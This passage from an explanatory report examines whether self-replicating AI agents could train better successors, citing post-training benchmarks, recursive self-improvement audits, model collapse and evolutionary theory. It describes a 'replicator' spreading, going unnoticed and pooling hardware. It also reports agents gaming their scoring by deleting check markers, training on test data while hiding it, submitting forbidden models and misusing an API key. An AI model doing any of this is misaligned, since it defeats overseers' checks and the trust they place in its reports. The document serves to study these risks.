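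In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and how to train on them. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the outer loop trained it. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve.

The outer loop is slow because it has to train and test a copy for every list. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds of 50 passages, with five lists per passage, take four to six hours. Zweiger and colleagues also found that when they applied one update after another to the same model, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse.

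SEAL also needs a set of questions and correct answers for every passage. An agent that collected documents from the internet would have the text but not the questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions, but then its misunderstandings could end up in the test. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any program for updating itself, including one that changes its harness, but that study and SEAL let the model choose only the training data and a few settings.

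### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked examples, only problems and a way to grade the answers. In a common version called GRPO, the copy writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The adjustment for each answer is proportional to

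(its score − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get an adjustment of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the copy learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be ones the copy solves some of the time but not always. A copy that solves a problem 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight.

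Self-play can keep the problems at the right level of difficulty. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improvement methods, describes two such systems. R-Zero alternates between training a challenger that sets problems and a solver that answers them. Absolute Zero makes up its own reasoning tasks and checks them by running code, so it doesn't need human-written problems or a stored list of answers.

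Reinforcement learning usually takes the most compute of these methods because the copy has to generate so much text. If it writes eight answers of 10,000 tokens to each of 1,000 problems, it produces 80 million tokens, and training a 27-billion-parameter model on them takes about nine GPU-hours. Generating the tokens takes longer than an estimate based only on the number of calculations, because memory speed limits how fast a model can produce text. A hundred such passes would need about 900 GPU-hours for the training alone.

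The method also depends on the checker being accurate. If a wrong answer can pass, training makes that answer more likely, and the copy gets better at passing the check instead of doing the task.

### Why a checkable score is scarce

An agent can produce modified copies of itself with little compute, but many of them are worse than the original. An improved weight file and a damaged one are the same size and look much alike, so the agent can tell them apart only by running the copies on tasks where it can recognise success.

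A model can fail to notice the damage its edits cause if it tests them on the wrong problems. The 9-billion-parameter model that reduced its own accuracy to zero had tested its edits 18 times, but only on problems it already got wrong. Its score on those problems could not fall, so the tests missed the damage.

Even a good test has to be large. Suppose that a model gets about 57% of its answers right and an edit adds two percentage points. To distinguish that gain from chance at two standard errors, an agent needs about

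2 × 0.57 × 0.43 × (2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 4,900

independent answers from each version. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the two versions would write about 98 million tokens, nearly as many as the fine-tuning example used. Paired tests can reduce the number. An agent that uses too few answers will keep changes that were merely lucky. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues with the list in random order, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit made the model worse on other problems.

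Testing many edits makes this worse, because the best score among many useless edits looks good by chance. Fan and colleagues dealt with this by checking the final edit on fresh problems, but the check was too small to rank the edits. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in the check, with a standard error of 1.2. On the new problems, one was nearly worthless and the other the best of all.

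An agent can also raise its score without improving. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from reporting results from tools they had never used. Their scoring program detected this by looking for markers in the agent's output. One version of the agent removed the code that wrote the markers, although it had been told not to change them. It got a perfect score while still inventing results. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and agents cheated more when it was not hidden.

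A replicator could reliably score some of the skills it needs. It could check mathematics against known answers, run tests on code, and see whether a new replica responds to a request. It is much harder to score whether a copy has become better at earning money or going unnoticed, because the result may take weeks to arrive and depends heavily on luck. The replicator could have its model judge its own work, but Zweiger and colleagues point out that the model's existing ability to judge then limits the improvement. For example, it could not reliably train a copy to produce better plans if it could not recognise them.

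## How well AI agents train models on a small budget

To train a successor, an agent has to know the methods, find or write training data, get the training program to run on the machine it has, notice when a run is going badly, and pick the best result. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do all of this without help.

### The task and the scoring

In each run, the agent gets one of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and have been pretrained on text but not post-trained. It also gets one of seven tests to prepare the model for, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU that rents for about $3 an hour. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. The tests cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school word problems (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), writing Python functions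 (HumanEval), creative writing, health advice, and function calling (BFCL), which means turning a request into a correctly formed command for another program.

Much of the agents' work is fixing problems that come up in training. When Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions, it began with 203,000 examples, and the run timed out after almost six hours with 38% of the training done. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, added a missing file that the trained model needed in order to load, and trained again. The score rose from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes.

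To get an overall score, Rank and colleagues average each test over the four base models and then weight the tests. The weight of a test is proportional to

1/(m − b),

where b is the average score of the unmodified base models and m is the average score of the versions that the models' makers post-trained themselves. This gives hard tests more weight, but it also has a simpler interpretation. The base models score 7.5% overall and the makers' versions 51.1%. For an agent with an overall score of S,

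(S − 7.5) ÷ (51.1 − 7.5)

is the share of the gap that the agent closed, averaged equally over the seven tests.

The rules forbid the agent to train on the test's questions or answers, change the grading program, or fine-tune any model but the one provided. An AI judge running on GPT-5.1 Codex checks the code from each run for violations, and a flagged run gets the base model's score. The judge can miss violations or flag runs that have none. The rules also let an agent grade every version of its model on the real test and submit the best one, so part of the final score may be luck.

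### Scores so far

Claude Opus 4.6 led the March 2026 results with 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap. More than a third of its gain came from function calling, where the models it trained averaged 76%, compared with 5% on competition mathematics.

Some of the other gains were easy to get. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, but the base models scored only 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required form. A model that learned only to guess in the right form would close 60% of the gap on that test, and the models that Opus 4.6 trained averaged 25.5%. Rank and colleagues also showed the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training. That scored 18.1%, better than most of the agents. The researchers expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing problems of this kind, but to find further progress much harder.

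An agent can beat a model's developers on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and another run brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developers' version. The agent could sacrifice the model's other abilities to do well on one test, while the developers had to produce a general assistant. Rank and colleagues also count Gemma's 33% on GPQA as a win over the 31% for Google's version, but the difference is about nine questions out of 448 and could be chance.

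Newer agents score higher. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, and *ANDES* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 28.6%.

### Open-weight models as trainers

A closed model can train a successor only while its provider keeps answering requests. Only open-weight models could do it unattended, and at first they did it poorly. The table includes two attempts to give them better tools, one by Zhao and colleagues and the other by Yu, Yin and colleagues in *AutoTrainess* (2026). OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with models from many companies.

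| Trainer | Weights | Harness and tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | Claude Code | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | OpenCode | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | open | OpenCode | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | OpenCode | 12.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | OpenCode | 10.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | open | OpenCode | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | OpenCode with AutoTrainess | 19.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | open | purpose-built harness | 21.6% |
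| GLM-4.7 | open | purpose-built harness with ANDES | 33.4% |

GLM-4.7, with only OpenCode as its harness, did not improve the models on average. The harness may partly explain this, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in OpenCode. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in OpenCode, so the open-weight models of early 2026 were probably also weaker at training models.

AutoTrainess gives the agent written procedures and scripts for each stage of training. The agent must check how the test presents its questions before formatting any examples, and must try a small training run before a large one. After each round it reads 15 of the trained model's answers, decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format, and writes an entry in a log. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 7.5 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.7. DeepSeek's gain was 13.6 points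 with Gemma as the base model but only 1.1 with SmolLM3. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 and one base model, removing only the training scripts lowered the score from 32.6% to 20.2%, below the 26.7% GPT-5.4 reached with no special tools. Either an incomplete set of tools hinders the agent or the scores vary a lot from run to run.

Zhao and colleagues got a bigger improvement from a weaker model. A better harness raised GLM-4.7's score from 7.5% to 21.6%. They then added ANDES, a tool in which language models write practice questions for a chosen skill, answer them, and criticise and rewrite the answers. The tool also reports which patterns of reasoning keep recurring, so the trainer can ask for something different next time. With ANDES, GLM-4.7 scored 33.4%. Opus 4.7 scored 28.6% without such a tool, so the result doesn't show that GLM-4.7 is the better trainer. It suggests that much of what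 the open-weight models lacked was know-how that people could write down. Both teams have published their code, which an agent could download.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 more evenly, using the same harness, the same base model and three of the tests, with three runs each. GLM-5.2 averaged 32.5% and Opus 4.6 averaged 33.3%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. GPT-5.2, in a different harness, averaged 19.0%. However, Opus 4.6 was no longer the strongest Claude model. Lim and colleagues had excluded Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 because those models' results varied too much or because the models trained on test data.

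All these open-weight trainers are large models, and PostTrainBench's single GPU is used only to train the small model. A replicator would also need hardware to run the trainer. Yu and colleagues also tried smaller trainers such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, close in size to the models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests, but they report only that its performance was subpar.

### Sticking to the first plan

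Lim and colleagues also examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. In a third of the runs, the agent never started training. In the others, the agents usually chose a method at the outset and kept to it. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts (2.1%) differed in training algorithm, data source or sequence of stages. The choice of method depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code mostly began by fine-tuning all the weights, while OpenAI's Codex mostly began with methods that need less computing power, such as LoRA.

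In one experiment, a second agent reviewed the trained models and made suggestions. The main agent accepted all 22 suggestions about details such as settings and output format, but none of the 21 about changing its approach. When a person told the agent partway through to switch approaches, the final score was up to 17 points higher than when the agent carried on from the same point. An unattended agent wouldn't have this help, and being willing to switch would gain it less, because the 17 points also reflect the person's judgement about what to switch to.

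*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests a more ambitious change, which is improving the training algorithm itself. Agents have four hours on one GPU to do this, and a fresh training run of up to twelve hours then tests whether the new version is better. Few submissions identify what is going wrong in the training and change it.

### Cheating

Agents in PostTrainBench often broke its explicit rules. In one group of agents, the judge flagged 23 cases of training on test data, across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the entire GPQA test, repeated it ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on function-calling test data that was mislabelled as training data. This agent also produced the 89% result,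 so that figure depends on the judge having caught every such run.

Agents also broke rules unrelated to test data. After repeated failures with one of Alibaba's base models, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's own post-trained version and acknowledged this in the code. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI API key that it was allowed to use only for grading. It noted the restriction two and a half hours into one run, but at about seven hours, after several failed attempts, it used the key to generate training examples. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in its context by then.

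Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, but this is weak evidence that more capable agents cheat more, because it is only one agent and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, had no flags. The harness seems to matter at least as much as the agent's capability. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3 as the trainer in several harnesses. It broke the rules in 8.2% of its submissions in Claude Code, 32.9% in Codex and 0.0% in RSI-Master, which limits the agent to a fixed set of operations and hides the test questions from the agents doing the training. These counts leave out attempts that the software blocked, so the 0.0% shows that the restrictions worked, but the model may still have tried to break the rules.

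Cheating matters more when an agent makes several candidate successors and keeps the one with the highest score. If each candidate has a one in seven chance of having been trained on the test, the rate for Opus 4.6, the chance that at least one of ten candidates was trained on it is 79%. That candidate will often score highest and become the successor, though it may be no better at anything else. In these benchmarks, somebody else sets the rules and checks the result, but a replicator would have to keep the test questions out of its training process itself. A replicator trying to make a successor that works would have less reason to cheat, but its model might still aim for a high score instead.

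Some of the other violations would make sense for a replicator. Downloading a better model is usually cheaper than training one. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, Kimi K3 mixed the weights of the maker's version into its own version at a ratio of one to four because the mixture scored better. This broke the benchmark's rules, but model merging is an ordinary way to improve a copy.

### Longer runs and larger models

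Du and colleagues gave Kimi K3 twelve hours per run. Starting from Qwen3-4B, it averaged 54.5% in RSI-Master, compared with 28.1% for the base model and 66.5% for Alibaba's version. These are plain averages for a single base model, so they aren't comparable with the PostTrainBench scores above. On eight GPUs, Kimi K3 also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scored 41.2% on a set of 182 programming problems, against 37.4% for Alibaba's version. That seven-problem lead is small enough to be chance, and the trained model scored lower than Alibaba's on competition mathematics and medicine.

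The longest of these tests had no single target. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents six days and up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to turn a 30-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia into a good general assistant. They told the agents only that unseen tests and human judges would assess the result. All ten produced a working assistant, although the base model had never learned even to end its answers. Across 12 tests, the best assistant, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's own assistant, which ran without its step-by-step reasoning. People rated these two assistants about equally after the researchers adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers.

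More computing power didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to the one DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained with about 1,000 GPU-hours. The agents then got three more days and the votes people had cast on their models. The model DeepSeek trained improved the most, from 207 rating points behind Nvidia's version to 35 behind, as its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Scores on the fixed tests barely moved. The agents' instructions didn't mention safety, and after the second round the model MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained was much more willing to help with harmful requests than before.

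### The remaining gap

In RSI Arena, unlike in PostTrainBench, agents trained a general assistant of about the size that has copied itself in tests. But even an agent that closed the whole gap with the maker's version would only match a model that a replicator could already download for free. To produce a better successor, an agent has to outperform the maker's version, and so far agents have clearly done so only on narrow tests such as function calling. A narrow improvement could still help a replicator if it were in a skill such as installing software on unfamiliar machines, but none of these benchmarks includes that skill.

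The agents also trained other models rather than copies of themselves, and none of those models then did any training. The model that Kimi K3 trained on eight GPUs came close to Alibaba's version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Yu and colleagues found too weak to be a good trainer.

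## Whether each generation can improve on the last

Gains build up over generations only if each successor can train a better one. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when the process that produces the improvements also gets better. PostTrainBench and RSI Arena stopped at the first successor, so evidence about later generations has to come from other experiments, many of which change only the harness.

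### How gains add up

Suppose that each round of improvement multiplies a system's ability by 1 + g. After n rounds, its ability is

A₀ × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ),

where A₀ is the ability it started with. If the first round adds 10%, the total depends heavily on what happens to g afterwards. The table gives ability as a multiple of A₀.

| Gain per round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
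|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| Halves each round (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Grows by a tenth each round (10%, 11%, 12.1%, …) | 1.78 | 4.36 | 134 |

When g halves each round, the gains sum to at most twice the first one, so ability never exceeds e^(2g) times its starting value, using the first round's g. Here that limit is 1.22 times. Nearly all the improvement comes in the first few rounds. When g grows, the first five rounds look much like steady growth, so the two are hard to distinguish in a short experiment.

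The table counts rounds rather than months, so if each round takes twice as long as the one before, progress keeps slowing even if g stays constant. Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. A system that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, although it gained fewer points than one that went from 50% to 60%.

### Better systems and better improvers

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), separates claims about the final system from claims about the improver, the procedure that proposes changes to that system. A rising score is evidence of a better system but only weak evidence about the improver, because the two usually change together.

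In an example from Chen and colleagues, two systems both score zero on a test, and any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver works on the first system and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, though the two are equal. An excellent improver can also look weak if its system already scores near the top of the test. A swap test avoids both mistakes by giving the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce.

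Chen and colleagues searched a preprint archive up to October 17, 2026, and found 90 experimental studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver and 23 of the 26 reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four. The fourth study tested STOP, a program that rewrites its own improvement code, and found that the rewritten improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

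The evidence about the systems themselves is better, but the audit's overall figures overstate it. In 60% of the 90 studies, researchers tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it. They tested the results of two or more complete runs in only 22%. A language model did most of the classifying and counted too many studies as meeting these criteria. In a random sample that people also classified, the figures were 45% and 14%. The audit covers only what papers report, so the other systems may still have improved.

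### What the published runs show

One of the four swap tests comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which describes a system that can write training data, edit its harness and fine-tune its model, and can also revise the procedures it uses for all three. The researchers made two copies of one version of the system and gave only one of them the revised improver. In the next round of improvement, that copy gained 7.2 points, while the copy with the original improver gained 4.9. A November 2026 roadmap by Liu and colleagues reports that the cumulative gains over five rounds were 26.2 and 20.7 points, so the lead grew from 2.3 points to 5.5. The gain per round still shrank on both paths, so the better improver raised g but didn't stop its decline. The matched budgets also leave out the resources spent revising the improver.

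A longer run changed only the harness. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one research agent proposes rewrites of another agent's code and keeps those that raise the score on hidden data. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The rewritten agent divided its effort among five strategies instead of always refining its best attempt. It also read short summaries of its earlier work instead of the full record, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter.

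Seven accepted rewrites are weak evidence of steady progress, because luck alone would produce several. Under simple assumptions, Chen and colleagues calculate that a system that tries 99 useless changes, and keeps any that beats the best score so far, will accept 4.2 of them on average. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted four and two rewrites, so the average over the three runs was 4.3. More convincingly, the final agent beat the original on four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, so at least some of the rewrites helped. However, the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so it is unclear whether the second half of the run added anything.

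Srikanth and colleagues also had the step-47 agent take over proposing rewrites, and compared it with the agent that people had built to do this. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average scores were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. They call this inconclusive and say that enough further runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive.

Gains shrank faster in ECG-RSI, another system in the audit. Over three rounds, it gained 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks, and its score fell on three of them in the last round. A system called DataFoundry did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance questions from 66.1 to 58.3. In a benchmark called RSIBench-Data, 78% of the searches that continued after reaching their best score ended with a lower one.

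The published runs therefore look most like the middle row of the table, though score ceilings may exaggerate the decline. None shows g growing from round to round. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and add that even if the improver did get better over a few generations, that would not imply sustained acceleration.

### What a model can teach itself

A model that writes its own training examples can draw only on what it already knows or can work out. The system in *MetaRSI / RSI2* has the same model answer each new question again without seeing the first answer, and rejects the question if the answers still disagree after a few revisions. This catches occasional mistakes but not those the model makes consistently.

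Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Two independent answers will both be right in 9% of cases and both be that wrong answer in 36%. About 80% of the matching pairs are then wrong, and training on them would make the model worse. If the percentages were reversed, about 80% of the matching pairs would be right. Training on matching answers therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. *MetaRSI / RSI2* acknowledges that such agreement cannot make up for knowledge the model lacks.

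An agent can get new information from tasks with checkable results and from documents people wrote, such as manuals, so the limit applies most strictly to a model that learns only from its own text.

Such a model also loses rare knowledge. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents a model writes, and its child trains on 10,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents contains the fact, so the child can't learn it. A fact that survives can still be lost in the next generation. If each child mentions the fact at the rate it appeared in the training data, there is a 73% chance that it will have disappeared by the fifth generation. A fact that appears in one of every 100 documents would last much longer.

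Researchers call this process model collapse. Hintze cites 2024 papers by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues as evidence for it, and a third by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that adding real data prevents it. Real documents help because they put the rare facts back in every generation. Hintze assumes that a line of replicators would have no such data. That is reasonable for a model that can only sample from its parent, but an agent with internet access could download as much human-written text as it can store.

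### Teaching a new network from scratch

Hintze's teaching experiment, from November 2026, measured how much one generation loses. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the smallest model in its family. Hintze first fine-tuned it to write a self-replication program when prompted. The program had the parent write a large amount of text, created a child network of the same design with random weights, and trained the child on the text. At each position in the text, the child learned to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than the text alone. The child also trained on the program at regular intervals, so that it could start the process again.

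After 2 billion tokens of training, which took two days on an H200 (a data-centre GPU) or three on a gaming card, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on a group of benchmarks. On a four-option test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, that would mean a score of 35%. The child did far better at copying the program. From about a billion tokens on, most of the copies it wrote worked, and many were exact. In one case, the copy a child wrote trained a grandchild.

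More training would help, but it is unclear how much. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits the data equally well. The child kept more of the facts its parent was surest of, as expected if rare knowledge is lost first. If every generation kept a third of the previous one's margin, a great-grandchild would have 4% of the original. Hintze expects further losses but measured only the first generation.

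Larger models would also take much longer to train. A 27-billion-parameter model is 45 times the size of this one, so training it on the same number of tokens would take about 90 days on one H200, if it fitted in memory. It would probably need more tokens as well.

A replicator that can read its own weight file has little reason to reproduce this way. Copying a 54-gigabyte file over a gigabit link takes about seven minutes and loses nothing. Hintze lists copying followed by fine-tuning as a possible mode of reproduction but did not test it, so there is no figure to compare with the one-third. Fine-tuning a copy should lose far less, because the copy starts with all of its parent's knowledge.

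They could still accumulate if each generation fine-tuned the last. The system in *MetaRSI / RSI2* avoids this by training every successor from the same original model on a growing collection of data, so each generation inherits the data but not the changed weights. An agent with a published model could do the same by downloading the original again.

### Misleading scores and the cost of testing

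A system that tests many useless changes will find some that look good by chance, and Chen and colleagues calculate how much better they will look. If each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score among the original and 99 useless changes will be about 5 points above the original's score.

A biased score does more damage. In a self-play study that Chen and colleagues describe, the share of its own answers that a model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so adding a judge from a different family may not be enough. In a robotics study, the scoring program counted the target as reached once the arm came within a certain distance. The agent learned to stop exactly at that distance, and the robot never completed the task in 123 rounds.

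Self-improvement does not always make this worse. On a set of GPU programming tasks, Srikanth and colleagues counted how often agents made changes that raised the measured speed but didn't help in real training. The rate fell from 55% for the original AIDE² agent to 32% for the final one, although the system had never selected for a lower rate. One likely reason is that the system selected agents using data they couldn't see. A rate of 32% is still high for a replicator whose work nobody checks.

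Smaller gains also need larger tests. The number of answers needed to distinguish a gain of g from chance is proportional to 1/g², so halving the gain makes the test four times as large. If a first gain of two points needs 98 million tokens of test answers, as estimated earlier, and each later gain is half the one before, the fifth test needs 256 times as many. If one GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second by working on many answers at once, the first test would take 27 hours and the fifth about 290 days. An agent with a few GPUs would therefore become unable to recognise improvements while it still had ideas for them.

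### Pooling scattered machines

A replicator with many copies might combine their hardware to train a larger model. In ordinary training, the GPUs exchange corrections after every step, which requires very fast connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens without such fast connections. Participants communicated over the internet and could join or leave at any time.

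Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes. It then shared only the largest changes, about one in 64, and rounded each to 2 bits. This made the update more than 146 times smaller. A validator checked the updates and rejected any that seemed faulty or copied. At download speeds of 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of 110, the exchange took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time training.

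The bandwidth figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the updates. Each number takes 12 bits for its position and 2 for its value, so an update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at 110 megabits a second takes 143 seconds, and downloading twenty updates at 500 megabits a second takes more than ten minutes. The participants probably had faster connections than these, or more than one each. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, sending one update would take 13 minutes.

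Hardware is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Because every participant trained the whole model, Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight B200s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs. About 17 participants contributed to a typical round, so the run used at least 135 of these GPUs at a time. The finished model was much weaker than models a replicator could download for free. It beat Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, on two of seven tests and trailed it by up to 5.4 points on the others.

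Pooled fine-tuning looks more practical. A LoRA add-on for a 27-billion-parameter model contains about 170 million numbers. If the same compression worked on it, an update would be about 5 megabytes, which a home connection could upload in two seconds. Each machine would still need room for the base model. Sharing test results would be even easier, because a hundred replicas could each try a different change and send the others only a description and a score. They would then have to retest the best change on fresh problems.

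### What large laboratories report

The best evidence for growing gains comes from companies with far more hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, though people still supply the goals. It also reports that the length of task an AI model can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven previously. In the compounding model, that raises g from about 10% a month to about 19%. In September, the company announced that Claude was significantly aiding the development of its successor, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026).

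These figures show faster progress but not how much of it AI caused. The companies also bought more computing power and hired more people over the same years. Code volume is also a poor measure of research progress. If writing code took half of a project's time and AI made that half eight times faster, the whole project would go only 1.8 times faster, because the other half, the experiments, would take as long as before. Anthropic says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

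### What an agent with a few GPUs could do

A small agent can use many of a laboratory's methods but has little of its computing power, new data or human judgement. On the evidence so far, it would probably get a few useful rounds of improvement before the gains became too small to detect.

Bigger improvements would come when companies published better models. The agent could download a new model in hours, though it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and perhaps adapt its harness. Over a year or two, its ability would depend more on what companies release than on the changes it made to itself.

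A gain that soon levels off could still affect whether a replicator spreads. Suppose each replica tries to copy itself three times in its lifetime and succeeds 30% of the time. R is then 0.9, so the population dies out. If self-improvement raised the success rate by a relative 21%, the total in the middle row of the table, the rate would be about 36% and R would be 1.09. The population could then grow, even if later generations didn't improve further.

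## What evolutionary theory says about copying programs

An agent that trains a successor tries to make it better. A population of replicas could also change without any agent intending it, because variants that leave more copies become more common. Biologists studying organisms worked out how fast this happens and what can prevent it, and their mathematics applies equally to programs.

### The Price equation

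George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to divide the change in a population over one generation into two parts. In a common modern notation, the equation from Price (1970) is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, such as how often it succeeds in installing a copy, and w is the number of offspring it leaves. A bar and E both mean the average over all parents. On the left, Δz̄ is the offspring's average trait value minus the parents' average. On the right, Δz is the average value of one parent's offspring minus that parent's own value. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if parents with a high z tend to leave more offspring.

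The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures change during transmission from parent to offspring. Suppose that two variants are equally common, and that a slow one leaves 1 offspring and a fast one leaves 3. Let z be 0 for the slow variant and 1 for the fast one, so that z̄ is the fast variant's share of the population. Then w̄ is 2, the average of w × z is 1.5, and

Cov(w, z)/w̄ = (1.5 − 2 × 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

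If every copy is exact, the transmission term is zero, and the fast variant goes from 50% to 75% in one generation. If one in five of its copies is instead the slow variant, the fast variant's Δz is −0.2, the transmission term is (3 × −0.2)/2/2 = −0.15, and its share reaches only 60%.

The transmission term can also be positive. When an agent fine-tunes its copies and they turn out better than their parent, the average rises even without selection, that is, even if every agent leaves the same number of offspring.

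Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that Price's equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. Gardner considers it valuable as a general definition of selection. Some critics have compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, and Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone learning the game needs to know. The equation isn't limited to genes, and Price's own example was a group of students whose chances of passing a course depend on their IQ.

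Price also rewrote the covariance as a product:

selection = (slope of fitness against the trait) × (variance of the trait).

Fitness here means a parent's number of offspring divided by the average. If either factor is zero, selection has no effect, so a million identical replicas cannot adapt. In the example with exact copying, the fast variant's share rises by 25 percentage points in the first generation, 15 in the second and about 6 in the third, because the variance shrinks as the slow variant disappears.

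The covariance also includes changes in the average caused by luck, such as when administrators happen to delete more replicas of one variant than of an equally good one. Gardner removes this effect by defining w as a parent's expected number of offspring, rather than its actual number.

### How accurate copying has to be

Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, asked how long a message can be if every copy contains random errors. Suppose a sequence has L units, and each has a probability u of being wrong in the copy. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). If the sequence leaves σ times as many copies as its competitors, it makes σe^(−uL) perfect copies for each copy of theirs. It persists only if that number is above 1, which means

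L < ln σ / u.

Biologists call this limit the error threshold. With an advantage of σ = 2 and one error per thousand units, the longest sequence that selection can maintain has about 690 units. Raising the advantage to 10 extends this only to 2,300, while cutting the error rate tenfold instead extends it to 6,900. Eigen concluded that copying must become more accurate as organisms carry more information.

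A population can cross the threshold and survive. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) illustrates this with two types. In a version with simple numbers, type A leaves 3 offspring, of which 40% work, and type B leaves 2, of which 70% work. A therefore leaves 1.2 working copies and B leaves 1.4, so B takes over although it reproduces more slowly. The population dies out only if no type leaves at least one working copy of itself on average. This is the same condition as for R, which counts only working replicas.

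*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) describes an experiment by Comas and colleagues on self-copying programs of 54 to 272 instructions. At high mutation rates, strains that tolerated errors consistently beat strains that copied faster, even in populations of only 250 programs.

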